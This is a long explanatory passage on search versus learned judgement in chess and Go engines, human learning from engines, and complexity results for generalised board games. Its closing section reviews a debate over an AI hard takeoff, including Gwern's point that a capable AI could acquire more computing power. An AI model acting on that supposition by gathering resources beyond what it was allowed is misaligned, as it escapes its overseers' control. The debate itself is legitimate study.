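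Search can't be credited with all 2,130 points, though, because it depends on the network's proposals and evaluations. A better network makes every playout more useful. A graph published by DeepMind (2017) shows AlphaGo Zero rising from random play to well above every earlier version over 40 days of training, during which the search method stayed the same and only the network changed. Because search and judgement multiply each other's effect, there is no unique way to divide the final rating between them.

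### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search a network could learn to imitate. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, producing about 15 billion evaluations. They trained transformers to predict these values. In play, the network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without examining any replies. Few of the positions in a new game appear in the training data, so memorisation can't explain its play.

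The largest network achieved a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games that programs play on, the two pools have different rating scales, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *CHSM8* (2026) later rated the same network at 2505 in games against Stockfish. When the network's top five moves all had winning chances above 99%, Stockfish checked this and chose among them, because the network could otherwise keep switching between different ways of winning.

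Other writers have called such networks grandmaster-level, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski prefer "master" in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). They object that the ratings come from online blitz and from games between programs, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports a 5–0 win for one of Leela's networks playing without search, but the human opponent was rated only a little above 2100. Slow games would be a harder test because a person can use the extra time, unlike a network that makes a single calculation.

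Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. The ratings below can be compared with one another but not with human ratings.

| Engine | Policy network only | Network evaluating each legal move | 400 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela's network, evaluating each legal move once, was only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 playouts. The better network made up for most of the benefit of a search more than ten times as large. But Leela still gained 440 points from its own search, so search still mattered. *CHSM8* gives a similar result for ChessLFM, a 2026 chess model that gains about 310 points from search by taking about 30 times as long per move. That is roughly 63 points per doubling of time, within the old rule of thumb.

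### Newer networks

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared an older Leela network with a new one of almost the same size. The new network treats the 64 squares as separate units and learns which squares matter to one another in a given position. Choosing moves by policy alone, the new network was rated 2374 and the older one 2096.

The developers then put both networks into the full engine and played 2,000 games at three time limits. The new network made the engine more than 100 points stronger. This is the best evidence here that judgement still matters in a leading engine, because they changed only the network. The new network also needs about 40% less calculation per position, so some of the gain may come from searching more positions in the same time. But even if the engine ran faster by that full amount, the extra search would add about 43 points at 60 points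 per doubling, and most of the gain would still come from better judgement.

In some chess positions, a network's judgement is right where a much larger search is wrong. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break through. An earlier network of this type gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes and evaluated the position as seven pawns better for the other side. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers helped develop Leela and chose this example, so it doesn't show how often a network is right when a large search is wrong.

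Judgement also involves more than spotting tactics. Miłosz and colleagues trained a chess network further on puzzles alone. It improved more at tactical puzzles than any other network in their study, but became about 260 points weaker in games.

### The search hidden in training

A network that plays without search still benefits from a great deal of search done beforehand. The Stockfish evaluations that Ruoss and colleagues used would have taken a single processor 8,864 days, or about 24 years. Leela's policy network learns by predicting how an earlier search divided its visits among the moves (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). Monroe and Chalmers used about 500 million games for their largest network, with roughly 200 positions per game and 600 nodes of search per move, or some 60 trillion nodes in total.

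Training can take much less computation than this. Braun trained his network in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, using about 100 billion searches. That is still as much search as playing a million moves at the highest search limit he used in games. The network needs training only once and can then play any number of games, so the training computation per game becomes small. But the result cannot show that judgement arises without search, since the network learned its judgement from search results.

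The network may also do something like search inside a single calculation. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that one of Leela's networks represents future moves internally. In some puzzles, its middle layers had found the winning move, but the last layers replaced it with a safer one. So playing "without search" means only that the program does not examine a tree of positions one by one.

### Better software and faster hardware

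The Stockfish team states that version 17 analyses at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. Six times the speed is about 2.6 doublings, so at 60 points per doubling, version 17 is about 155 points stronger on the same computer. The team's figure doesn't show how much of this gain comes from evaluating positions better and how much from choosing better lines to search.

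Stockfish's shrinking gain from tablebases hints that its evaluation has improved. According to *Useful data*, a copy of the project's records, access to six-piece tablebases added about 15 points to versions 6 to 8. The benefit shrank after the developers introduced a neural network for evaluation in version 12, and it was 2.7 points for version 15. The newer versions apparently play these endings well enough to need the exact answers much less, though deeper search probably helps too.

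A comparison with Deep Blue suggests that speed explains only part of chess engines' lead over humans. Deep Blue evaluated over 100 million positions a second when it narrowly beat Kasparov in 1997, and Stockfish can search about five times as many on the best machines. At 60 points per doubling of speed, that adds about 140 points, and even at 120 it adds only about 280. The rest of the present lead would have to come from better software. These figures are rough because the two machines do different amounts of work per position. Go gives stronger evidence against speed as the explanation, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Extra hardware still helped AlphaGo, and *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the gain from running it on a cluster of machines at about 200 points.

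### Reading and judgement in Shin's match

Morse told Lantz that Shin was better than KataGo at reading, or working out sequences of moves, in all three of their games. He then softened this, saying that the two read at "quite a similar level" and that KataGo was far better at judging the resulting positions. Shin might read two completely different lines and find that he is still ahead by seven, eight or nine points in each. To choose between them, he has to add up many small features of each position correctly, which Morse thinks no human can do reliably.

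This fits the way KataGo usually beats people. According to Morse, it occasionally gains three points from a clear mistake, but it wins mostly because its opponent loses a fraction of a point on many moves, each loss too small for the player to notice. A player who reads perfectly could still lose points this way.

Morse's comparison is an expert's impression of three games, and nobody has measured reading and judgement separately in Shin's play. KataGo's judgement in the match also relied partly on search, which can correct the network's first estimate of a position. A match between Shin and KataGo's network without search would separate the effects of search and judgement much better.

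## How much have humans improved by studying engines?

The gap between humans and engines has two possible sources. People may lack knowledge they could use, such as the fact that a trusted corner sequence leaves one side worse off. Or the task may be too much for a human brain in the time available, such as searching 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If KataGo beats professionals mainly because it judges positions better, some of that judgement may be knowledge that people can learn.

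Studying engines helps to separate the part of the gap due to missing knowledge from the part due to the limits of the human brain. If professionals' heuristics had already been close to the best a brain can use, they would have learned little from engine moves. Any improvement therefore shows that missing knowledge accounted for at least that much of the gap. A lack of improvement would have been harder to interpret, because engines give moves without reasons and people might fail to learn something they could have used.

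### Seventy years of professional Go

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, applied this test to more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used the first 60 moves of each game and compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's choice in the same position. Their quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the player's gives 49%, the player scores 97.

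The quality of professionals' decisions changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The comparison allows for differences between individual players, so the rise does not simply reflect stronger players entering the profession. Generations of full-time professionals had barely improved on their predecessors' openings, but this plateau was not a human limit, because professionals played better moves within a few years of seeing the engines' moves.

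In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) measured the same change with another engine, Leela Zero, using the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when the first publicly available engine stronger than the best humans came out, each move lowered the player's winning chance by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of 30.5%. Over a player's 15 moves, the improvement adds up to about 11 percentage points, although opponents were improving too.

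Other comparisons support the view that engine study caused the improvement. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, and their winning rate against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. Players in China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was much greater, improved more than players in Japan. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program rated just below 2000 when the best humans were rated about 3800, so professionals apparently benefited only from a program that played better than they did.

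Both studies use an engine to grade moves, so a player who adopts engine habits will score better even where those habits are no better than the old ones. The young players' results against older opponents partly avoid this problem because they come from games between people. But the estimated gain in their winning rate was only 2.4 percentage points after controlling for rank and other factors.

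### New moves

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their collection. After 2016 this move tended to come earlier in the game, and its quality improved more than that of other moves. The figures below compare move quality with that of ordinary moves before the change.

| | Before strong engines | After |
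|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before studying engines, professionals lost about 0.6 points when they left known sequences, and afterwards they lost about 0.1. They had become much better at choosing when to deviate, or what to play when they did.

The study's title attributes the improvement in decisions to novelty, which is hard to support from the table alone. Only one of the 60 moves analysed in each game is the first new move, so its extra improvement of 0.515 points adds less than 0.01 to the average for the whole opening, while ordinary moves improved by 0.60. Novelty could still have helped indirectly, if players who questioned old patterns also thought harder about their other moves. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better decisions.

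### Memorised openings or better judgement?

Professionals might simply have memorised engine openings. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found strong signs of this in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up 8 to 13% of all patterns played. After strong engines became available, their share rose to as much as 37%. One pattern that professionals had almost never played reached 18.7%.

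Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on later parts of the game. This complicates the question, because memorising an opening saves time that players can use to improve later moves they haven't memorised.

Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the improvement. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and the quality of those moves rose too. So did the quality of moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left every recorded sequence by move 21. Players also replied better just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from engine games to the collection, dated just before the change, so that copied engine sequences would no longer count as new. This hardly changed the rise in novelty.

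These tests rule out the simplest form of memorisation, in which players recite whole openings move by move. They are less good at ruling out memorised corner sequences. A whole-board position can be new even when both players know the sequence in every corner by heart, so memorised moves can continue well past move 20. Players can also memorise an engine's second choice, or its reply to a common mistake.

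The two findings about variety are compatible because professionals now use fewer corner patterns but combine them in new ways across the board. Morse told Lantz that the main lesson from engines was that a player can break off almost any pattern early if the rest of the board justifies it. He thinks top players now rely less on long sequences and more on opening principles. A player who has memorised a pattern still needs judgement to know when to break it off.

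Improvement later in the game would be better evidence of judgement, but it was smaller. In the study by Choi and colleagues, young players' extra improvement over older ones averaged 0.203 percentage points a move across the first 30 moves and 0.050 across the first 180. This implies an average of about 0.02 points for moves 31 to 180, a tenth of the figure for the first 30. Part of the drop may come from the measure, because once one player is far ahead, even a poor move barely changes the chance of winning.

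A preprint on whole games suggests that the change in style, at least, extends beyond the opening. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would own each point, added a stone at random, and checked which groups and contested areas changed together. They combined these links into a single number, called tension, and summed it over the first 200 moves.

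Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its pre-2008 level. Professionals now leave nearly as much tension unresolved as engines do. Among amateurs, stronger players have less tension in their games than weaker ones, so general improvement would not explain the rise.

The timing is a problem for the explanation in the preprint's title. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to early programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were far weaker than professionals, who could have learned little from them. Something else must have started the rise, even if engines later accelerated it.

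### Training with chess computers

Chess players could practise against computers long before computers were stronger than grandmasters. Chess computers spread through Western countries from the late 1970s, but according to INSEAD Knowledge, a microchip shortage kept them out of the Soviet Union. Gaessler and Piezunka used this difference in *Training with AI* (2023) to study more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Players with access to the computers improved, apparently because the computers replaced scarce human training partners.

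Choi and colleagues note in their summary of the study that the players who benefited were weaker than the computers. The study therefore shows that people improve with more practice, but not that the best players lacked knowledge. Gaessler and Piezunka also found that the computers did not make typically human mistakes, so people who trained with them did not learn to exploit those mistakes. Players whose moves improve by an engine's standard may therefore do less well against people than the improvement would suggest.

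### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) ran a small experiment to test directly whether elite players can learn ideas found only in an engine, DeepMind's AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network produces a long list of internal numbers for each position it processes. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. They looked for directions that fitted the plans AlphaZero chose in its search, preferring those that used as few of the numbers as possible.

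They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained another program on examples of it and checked whether the program got better at choosing the corresponding moves. For the remaining concepts, they selected positions in which the idea mattered and used them as puzzles.

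Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first tried a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
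|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. There was no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. The grandmasters may also have learned what sort of move AlphaZero tends to choose, which would help on the test but not necessarily in a game, and nobody measured their play afterwards.

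The individual puzzles show more clearly what was new. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the natural square. Any grandmaster knows the idea of provoking a weakness, but here the displaced pawn made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. This grandmaster found none of the four moves for the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

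Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected the right move in a different puzzle after it. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero and humans use many of the same ideas but prioritise them differently. If so, humans play worse partly because they lack a sense of when to set a familiar principle aside, which is harder to memorise than an opening.

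### Shin Jinseo's training

Shin Jinseo has probably learned more from engines than any other professional. In a 2019 interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, he said he had used an engine since 2017 to review positions and predict opponents' early moves. Live in the Future reports that he works through KataGo's recommended moves every morning, which he compares to an ascetic practice. He links becoming world number one around 2020 to an improvement in KataGo at about that time.

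His moves match the engine's first choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals, according to the same report. Most of his moves still differ from that choice, but many of these lose little or nothing. The match rate therefore indicates how closely he follows engine style and is only a rough guide to his strength.

The match in Seoul showed both kinds of learning. In game 2, Shin played a sequence of more than 50 moves from memory, one of the joseki that came into Go with engines, as Korea JoongAng Daily notes. Morse told Lantz that Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo. But he could not have memorised the middle-game fight that followed, or most of game 3.

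Commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from engines, a human would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. Shin now seems to break even with about two stones, so if Park is right, studying engines has narrowed the gap to KataGo by at least one stone, or about 14 points.

Morse thinks that past masters such as Honinbo Shusaku and Go Seigen, who never saw an engine, could nearly match today's top 50 apart from Shin. That is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gain from engine study, which would mean the past masters were far more talented than today's leading professionals. Neither opinion is easy to test now that professionals routinely study with engines.

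### How much of the gap is left

Professionals improved most in the opening, but about 70% of their average loss there, measured against Leela Zero's choices, remained in games up to 2019. Later play probably has more room for improvement. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the late middle game, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have learned to enter more complicated positions, but they still handle them worse than engines do.

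Humans may still be able to close some of the remaining gap. Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor, thinks top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind engine moves (*MIT Technology Review*, quoted in *Article*, a forum post by towforce, 2026). If so, better explanations could help players improve further. Morse doubts that any human can judge close positions reliably, which suggests a limit to such gains. The large studies of move quality end in 2019 and 2021, so they cannot show whether professionals have kept improving since or levelled off.

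## What do intractability proofs for large boards say about the real boards?

The proofs that generalised chess and Go are intractable apply to engines as much as to people, so the capacity of the human brain is not the only limit on how well anyone can play. But each proof assumes a particular rule about repeated positions, and all of them concern boards that grow without limit.

### The theorems and their rules

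The rules of Go work unchanged on larger boards. For chess, mathematicians keep one king on each side and add other pieces in proportion to the board's size. They then ask whether the player to move can force a win from a given position on an n-by-n board.

Such problems fall into classes by how much time or memory they take to solve as n grows. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps. PSPACE allows unlimited time but only polynomial memory. EXPTIME allows exponential time, such as 2^n steps, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. A problem is hard for a class if a computer can quickly translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

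Lichtenstein and Sipser's *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980) gave the first result of this kind for a popular board game. Bläser and Czerner's *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) reviews later results and adds a new theorem.

| Game | Rule on repetition | Result | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | none | EXPTIME-complete | Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981 |
| Chess | draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress | PSPACE-complete | Storer |
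| Chess | no position may repeat | EXPSPACE-complete | Robson, 1984 |
| Go | left out of the proof | PSPACE-hard | Lichtenstein and Sipser, 1980 |
| Go | Japanese ko rule | EXPTIME-complete | Robson, 1983 |
| Go | no position may repeat | open | – |
| Go | no position may repeat, with the earlier positions given in compact form | EXPSPACE-complete | Bläser and Czerner, 2026 |

The repetition rule matters because it affects how long a game can last. Tournament chess also has a fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left this rule out. If the rule is included and its move limit grows only polynomially in n, the longest possible game also grows polynomially, and chess drops to PSPACE-complete.

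In Go the problem is ko, a shape in which the two players could take turns recapturing a single stone forever. The Japanese rule forbids only an immediate recapture, so a player must first move elsewhere. With three kos on the board, the players can still repeat the same cycle of positions, and the game then has no result. The Chinese rules as written forbid repeating any whole-board position, a restriction called superko.

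Under superko, the legal moves depend on every earlier position. Bob Hearn, who has tried to settle Go's complexity under this rule, explains that both halves of Robson's 1983 proof then fail, so Go is known only to be PSPACE-hard and no harder than EXPSPACE. Hearn also traces a common claim that Go is PSPACE-complete to a textbook proof about a modified version of Go in which very long games are impossible. Bläser and Czerner made the first progress on the superko problem in more than 40 years, but only by supplying a circuit that recognises the earlier positions.

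### Why EXPTIME-complete means provably intractable

Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time solution. One is whether a given program, when fed its own text of length n, answers yes within 2^n steps. A computer can find out in exponential time by running the program for that many steps. If a polynomial-time program could also find out, reversing its answers would give another polynomial-time program, Q, which answers yes about a program exactly when that program does not answer yes to its own text within 2^n steps. Adding blank lines to Q's text can make n large enough for Q to finish within 2^n steps. Fed that text, Q would have to answer yes if and only if it does not answer yes, so no such polynomial-time program can exist.

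Generalised chess is EXPTIME-hard, which means that a fast translation can turn any question of size m in EXPTIME into a chess position on a board of side at most m^a, for some fixed a. If a method could judge every position on a board of side n in n^b steps, it would answer the original question in about m^(ab) steps, which is still polynomial. That contradicts the result about programs, so no polynomial-time method can judge every position in generalised chess when the length of games is unlimited. Generalised Go under Japanese rules is intractable for the same reason.

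Chess on an n×n board can be solved in exponential time by working backward from finished games. Each of the n² squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(n²) arrangements, apart from details such as castling rights.

NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that a computer cannot also find those solutions in polynomial time, so a proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that it is intractable only if P and NP differ, as most researchers believe. The same is true of PSPACE-hardness, because nobody has proved that PSPACE differs from P. The proof of intractability is therefore unconditional for chess without the fifty-move rule, but the proof for chess with a polynomial version of that rule depends on a conjecture. So does the proof for Go under superko, unless the problem includes a compact record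 of earlier positions.

### Positions that work as logical circuits

Mathematicians prove that a game is hard by building positions in which finding the winner means solving some other hard problem. Lichtenstein and Sipser started with a game in which two players take turns setting the variables in a logical formula to true or false, and the first player wins if the formula ends up true.

In a game on the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", the first player sets a and the second sets b. The second player wins by copying the first player's choice, which makes one of the two clauses false. With more variables and clauses, such strategies become hard to find, and deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete.

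The next step turns this into a game on a map of points connected by arrows. The players take turns moving a marker along the arrows. They may not revisit a point, and a player who cannot move loses. Each variable is a fork with one route for true and another for false. After all the forks, the second player picks a clause they claim is false, and the first player answers with a variable they claim makes it true. The marker then heads back to that variable's fork, where the route taken earlier decides who wins.

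Lichtenstein and Sipser then draw the map on a Go board. Black has almost surrounded an enormous white group, so large that its survival decides the game. White can escape only through one gap, which leads into narrow pipes between black and white stones. The pipes represent the arrows and meet at junctions that represent the points.

At the junction where White has a choice, White plays at the mouth of one pipe and Black has to block. White continues, and Black blocks again. If White plays anywhere else, Black wins within two moves. If Black fails to block, White captures three stones and connects to a safe group. As long as both sides avoid an immediate loss, they are playing the logical game.

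Each variable in this construction is set only once, so the logical game is short. A proof of EXPTIME-hardness needs a game in which players can change variables back and forth. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein used one in which each player has a set of variables, changes one of them on every turn, and loses if a certain formula becomes true. With k variables, 2^k combinations are possible, so play can last exponentially long. On their chessboards, nearly all the pieces are locked in place. A rook's position represents a variable's value, and a queen can get through to checkmate only if the rooks leave the right corridors open.

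Go needs kos for this. In *Paper “Complexity of Go” by Robson* (Castelán Castro, 2018), a mailing-list discussion, Marcel Crâşmaru presents a puzzle that shows how they work as switches. White's group can escape by a ladder only if

(x or y) and (y or z)

where x, y and z are true when White holds the top, middle and bottom ko. White holds only the top one at first. Black has just taken the middle one, so White can't retake it yet. The solution is to take the bottom ko, which makes the formula true and threatens to escape. Black has to take the top one, making the formula false again. But White has now played elsewhere and may retake the middle ko, after which the formula is true whatever Black does.

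Even this puzzle was hard to judge. John Tromp, a computer scientist known for his work on Go, at first thought White was lost. His later attempt to build the same puzzle with fewer stones failed because Black could connect two stones and break one of the kos.

### One board of fixed size

The theorems describe how difficulty grows with board size, so formally they imply nothing about any single board. Lichtenstein and Sipser acknowledge that a large table could in principle contain a winning strategy for Go on the 19-by-19 board. Looking up a move in it would take a fixed amount of time, but the table would be enormous. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements. But a growth theorem doesn't rule out a shorter description of perfect play on this board.

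The number of possible games doesn't prove that a game is difficult either. Fraenkel uses nim as an example. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, but the winning strategy is simply to write the heap sizes in binary and always leave an even number of ones in every column. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so whoever has to move loses against correct play. Shannon's 10^120 variations therefore don't rule out an equally simple strategy for chess. For chess without the fifty-move rule, the 1981 theorem rules out such a strategy that works on boards of every size, but not one that works only on the 8-by-8 board.

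The evidence that real boards are hard comes mostly from attempts to solve them. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, found the exact value of 23 boards under superko for the first time, but none has more than 30 points. Their program solves the 5-by-5 board in 16 minutes with six threads, while the best earlier program needed 5.25 hours with six processes. The 19-by-19 board is still far too large to solve.

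The repetition rule also has practical effects on small boards. An older solver took 3.3 seconds for the 4-by-4 board with the basic ko rule and 1.1 hours with a form of superko, because under superko it could not safely reuse results for positions reached by different routes. With perfect play on the 4-by-7 board, Black wins all 28 points under the basic rule but only 12 under superko. The rule that decides the complexity class can therefore matter on a real board, although it changed the value of only one other board for which Kharma and Schintke compare the two rules.

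### Positions that players never reach

A problem counts as intractable if every fast method fails on some positions, even if it succeeds on all the others. The positions in the proofs are very strange. Bläser and Czerner quote Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's own remark that "players would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions". Lichtenstein and Sipser acknowledge that their theorem does not bear directly on the best strategy from an empty board.

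Bläser and Czerner's positions can arise by legal play, but only if the players cooperate. While they set up the history, one player sometimes passes to let the other capture and rebuild a group that decides the game, which nobody trying to win would do.

Some hardness results involve familiar parts of the game. Crâşmaru and Tromp proved that deciding whether a group can escape a ladder is PSPACE-complete, and Crâşmaru proved the same for problems about whether a group lives or dies. Wolfe proved in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* that finding the best order of play in an endgame of many separate contests is PSPACE-hard. KataGo made mistakes in such endgames against the exact solver, so this theorem concerns a real weakness of engines. But an ordinary ladder is easy to read, and most endgames contain few contests whose order can change the winner.

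### Playing well without solving the game

The theorems also concern exact answers, while many hard problems have good approximate ones. Gwern's example is the travelling salesman problem, the NP-hard problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

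Approximating the score doesn't by itself avoid the difficulty in Go. In Lichtenstein and Sipser's positions, enlarging the huge white group widens the gap between winning and losing scores without limit, so an estimate of the margin to within ten points would reveal the winner. If P and PSPACE differ, then, no fast method can guarantee even a rough estimate of the margin in every position. Engines avoid the problem by giving up the guarantee, so they will misjudge some positions badly.

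A player can do this because winning only requires making fewer serious mistakes than the opponent. The theorems set the same limit for both players and don't show how far either is from it. Hearn also doubts that these complexity questions matter for Go programs.

### Are random Go positions hard in practice?

A complexity theorist who replied to Gwern online accepted the objections about worst cases and constant factors, but argued that many problems are also hard in practice and that complexity theory helps explain why. The theorist's example was finding the winner and the exact margin under perfect play from a randomly chosen Go position. The theorist thought there was almost certainly no good algorithm for this, and that even a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy might not solve one such position before the end of the universe.

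This is a plausible guess, but it does not follow from Robson's theorem, because a problem can be EXPTIME-complete and still be easy for nearly all inputs. The better reason to believe it is that a random position probably contains many groups whose survival depends on one another, with no obvious way to divide the board into separate contests. Engines and professionals learned their judgement from positions that arise in play, and that judgement may help little in random ones.

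Gwern answered that Go boards of this kind don't arise naturally. That is true when both players want a normal position, but an opponent can create hard positions on purpose, as the adversary did against KataGo with rings of stones. Hard positions therefore matter more in a game than in planning a delivery route, where nobody is trying to make the map difficult.

The theorist didn't think the hardness of random positions would protect human players, since a program can beat people consistently without solving Go. People and engines also wouldn't necessarily judge such positions equally badly. Amateurs judge the rings better than KataGo does, but in another kind of complicated position, an engine's faster calculation might give it a large advantage.

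### Checkers and Othello

If a game's complexity class predicted how much room there is above the best humans, games in the same class should have similar room. Checkers and Othello are a useful test because both now have a known result, so people can be compared with perfect play as well as with programs.

On n × n boards, checkers and chess have the same complexity under each type of repetition rule. Both are EXPTIME-complete with no limit on the length of games, PSPACE-complete if the game is drawn after n³ moves by each side without progress, and EXPSPACE-complete if no position may repeat. The greatest checkers player was Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician who lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years. In 1992 he beat Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer's team in Canada, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. They met again in 1994, but Tinsley withdrew because of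 illness after six draws and died the following year.

In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw. *MARK RUBERY CHESS* quotes Schaeffer as saying that the game has 5 × 10^20 positions and that dozens of computers had worked on it almost continuously since 1989, except between 1997 and 2001. Schaeffer expected chess to remain unsolved for a very long time without a fundamental breakthrough.

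Othello is PSPACE-complete. Each move places a disc on an empty square and turns over the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Since discs stay on the board, a game on the usual 8-by-8 board lasts at most 60 moves. In 1997 the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced a computer proof that Othello is a draw.

| Game | Class on n-by-n boards | Approximate number of positions | True result | Best humans against programs |
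|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | EXPTIME-complete without a draw rule | 5 × 10^20 | draw, 2007 | Tinsley won 4–2 with 33 draws in 1992 |
| Othello | PSPACE-complete | 10^28 | draw, 2023 | Murakami lost 0–6 in 1997 |
| Chess | EXPTIME-complete without a draw rule | 10^43 | unknown | engines lead by roughly 400 to 700 points |
| Go | EXPTIME-complete with the Japanese ko rule | 10^170 | unknown | Shin needs about two stones |

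The complexity class doesn't even predict which game people solve first. Checkers is in a higher class than Othello but was solved 16 years earlier because it has far fewer positions.

The room above human play doesn't follow the complexity class either. In checkers, Tinsley lost two of his 39 games against Chinook in 1992. If he had lost only that often to a perfect player and drawn the rest, Elo's formula would put the perfect player 18 points above him. A perfect player might set harder problems than Chinook did, so the real figure could be higher. But in chess, which is in the same class, the best engines are already hundreds of points above the champion. In Othello, whose class is no higher and may be lower, Murakami lost every game of his match against Logistello.

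Features unrelated to how the games grow on larger boards probably explain more. Strong checkers players draw most of their games, which leaves a perfect player few chances to win. In Othello, a single move can flip discs in several directions, so people have trouble picturing the board a few moves ahead, but programs don't.

A game can leave room above human play without being intractable. Nim has a simple winning rule, and a person who knows it can play perfectly with three small heaps. With fifty heaps of several thousand objects each, the same person would need a long time to work out a move that a computer finds at once, and would lose a fast game.

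## Do chess and Go refute the claim that hard problems leave little room above humans?

Nim leaves room above human play even though it is tractable. The more disputed claim is that even a far more intelligent solver will do only a little better than people on an intractable problem.

### Where the claim comes from

In two blog posts that Gwern quotes, the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam argued against a "hard takeoff", in which AIs design successively better AIs and far surpass human intelligence within days or weeks. He objected that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His example was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard, because even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times the work when the problem doubles in size. He thought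 the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows in a similar way.

A chart by one of Naam's readers, Paul Baumbart, turned this into a small model, in which intelligence means the ability to do AI research. A designer of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, and every generation has the same time and hardware, a designer of intelligence I can build an AI of intelligence

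2 × √I

The generations then have intelligence 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. If difficulty grows exponentially, the formula becomes 2 + ln(I) and the limit is about 3.15. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway.

But a limit of 4 is four times the intelligence of the people who built the first AI, so Gwern objects that an end to self-improvement matters little if it comes well above the human level. Gwern adds that Naam's argument assumes fixed resources, although a capable AI could acquire more computing power. Naam may be partly right on the narrower question of a runaway. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggested. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so a feedback loop could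 fall short of a true runaway and still be very fast.

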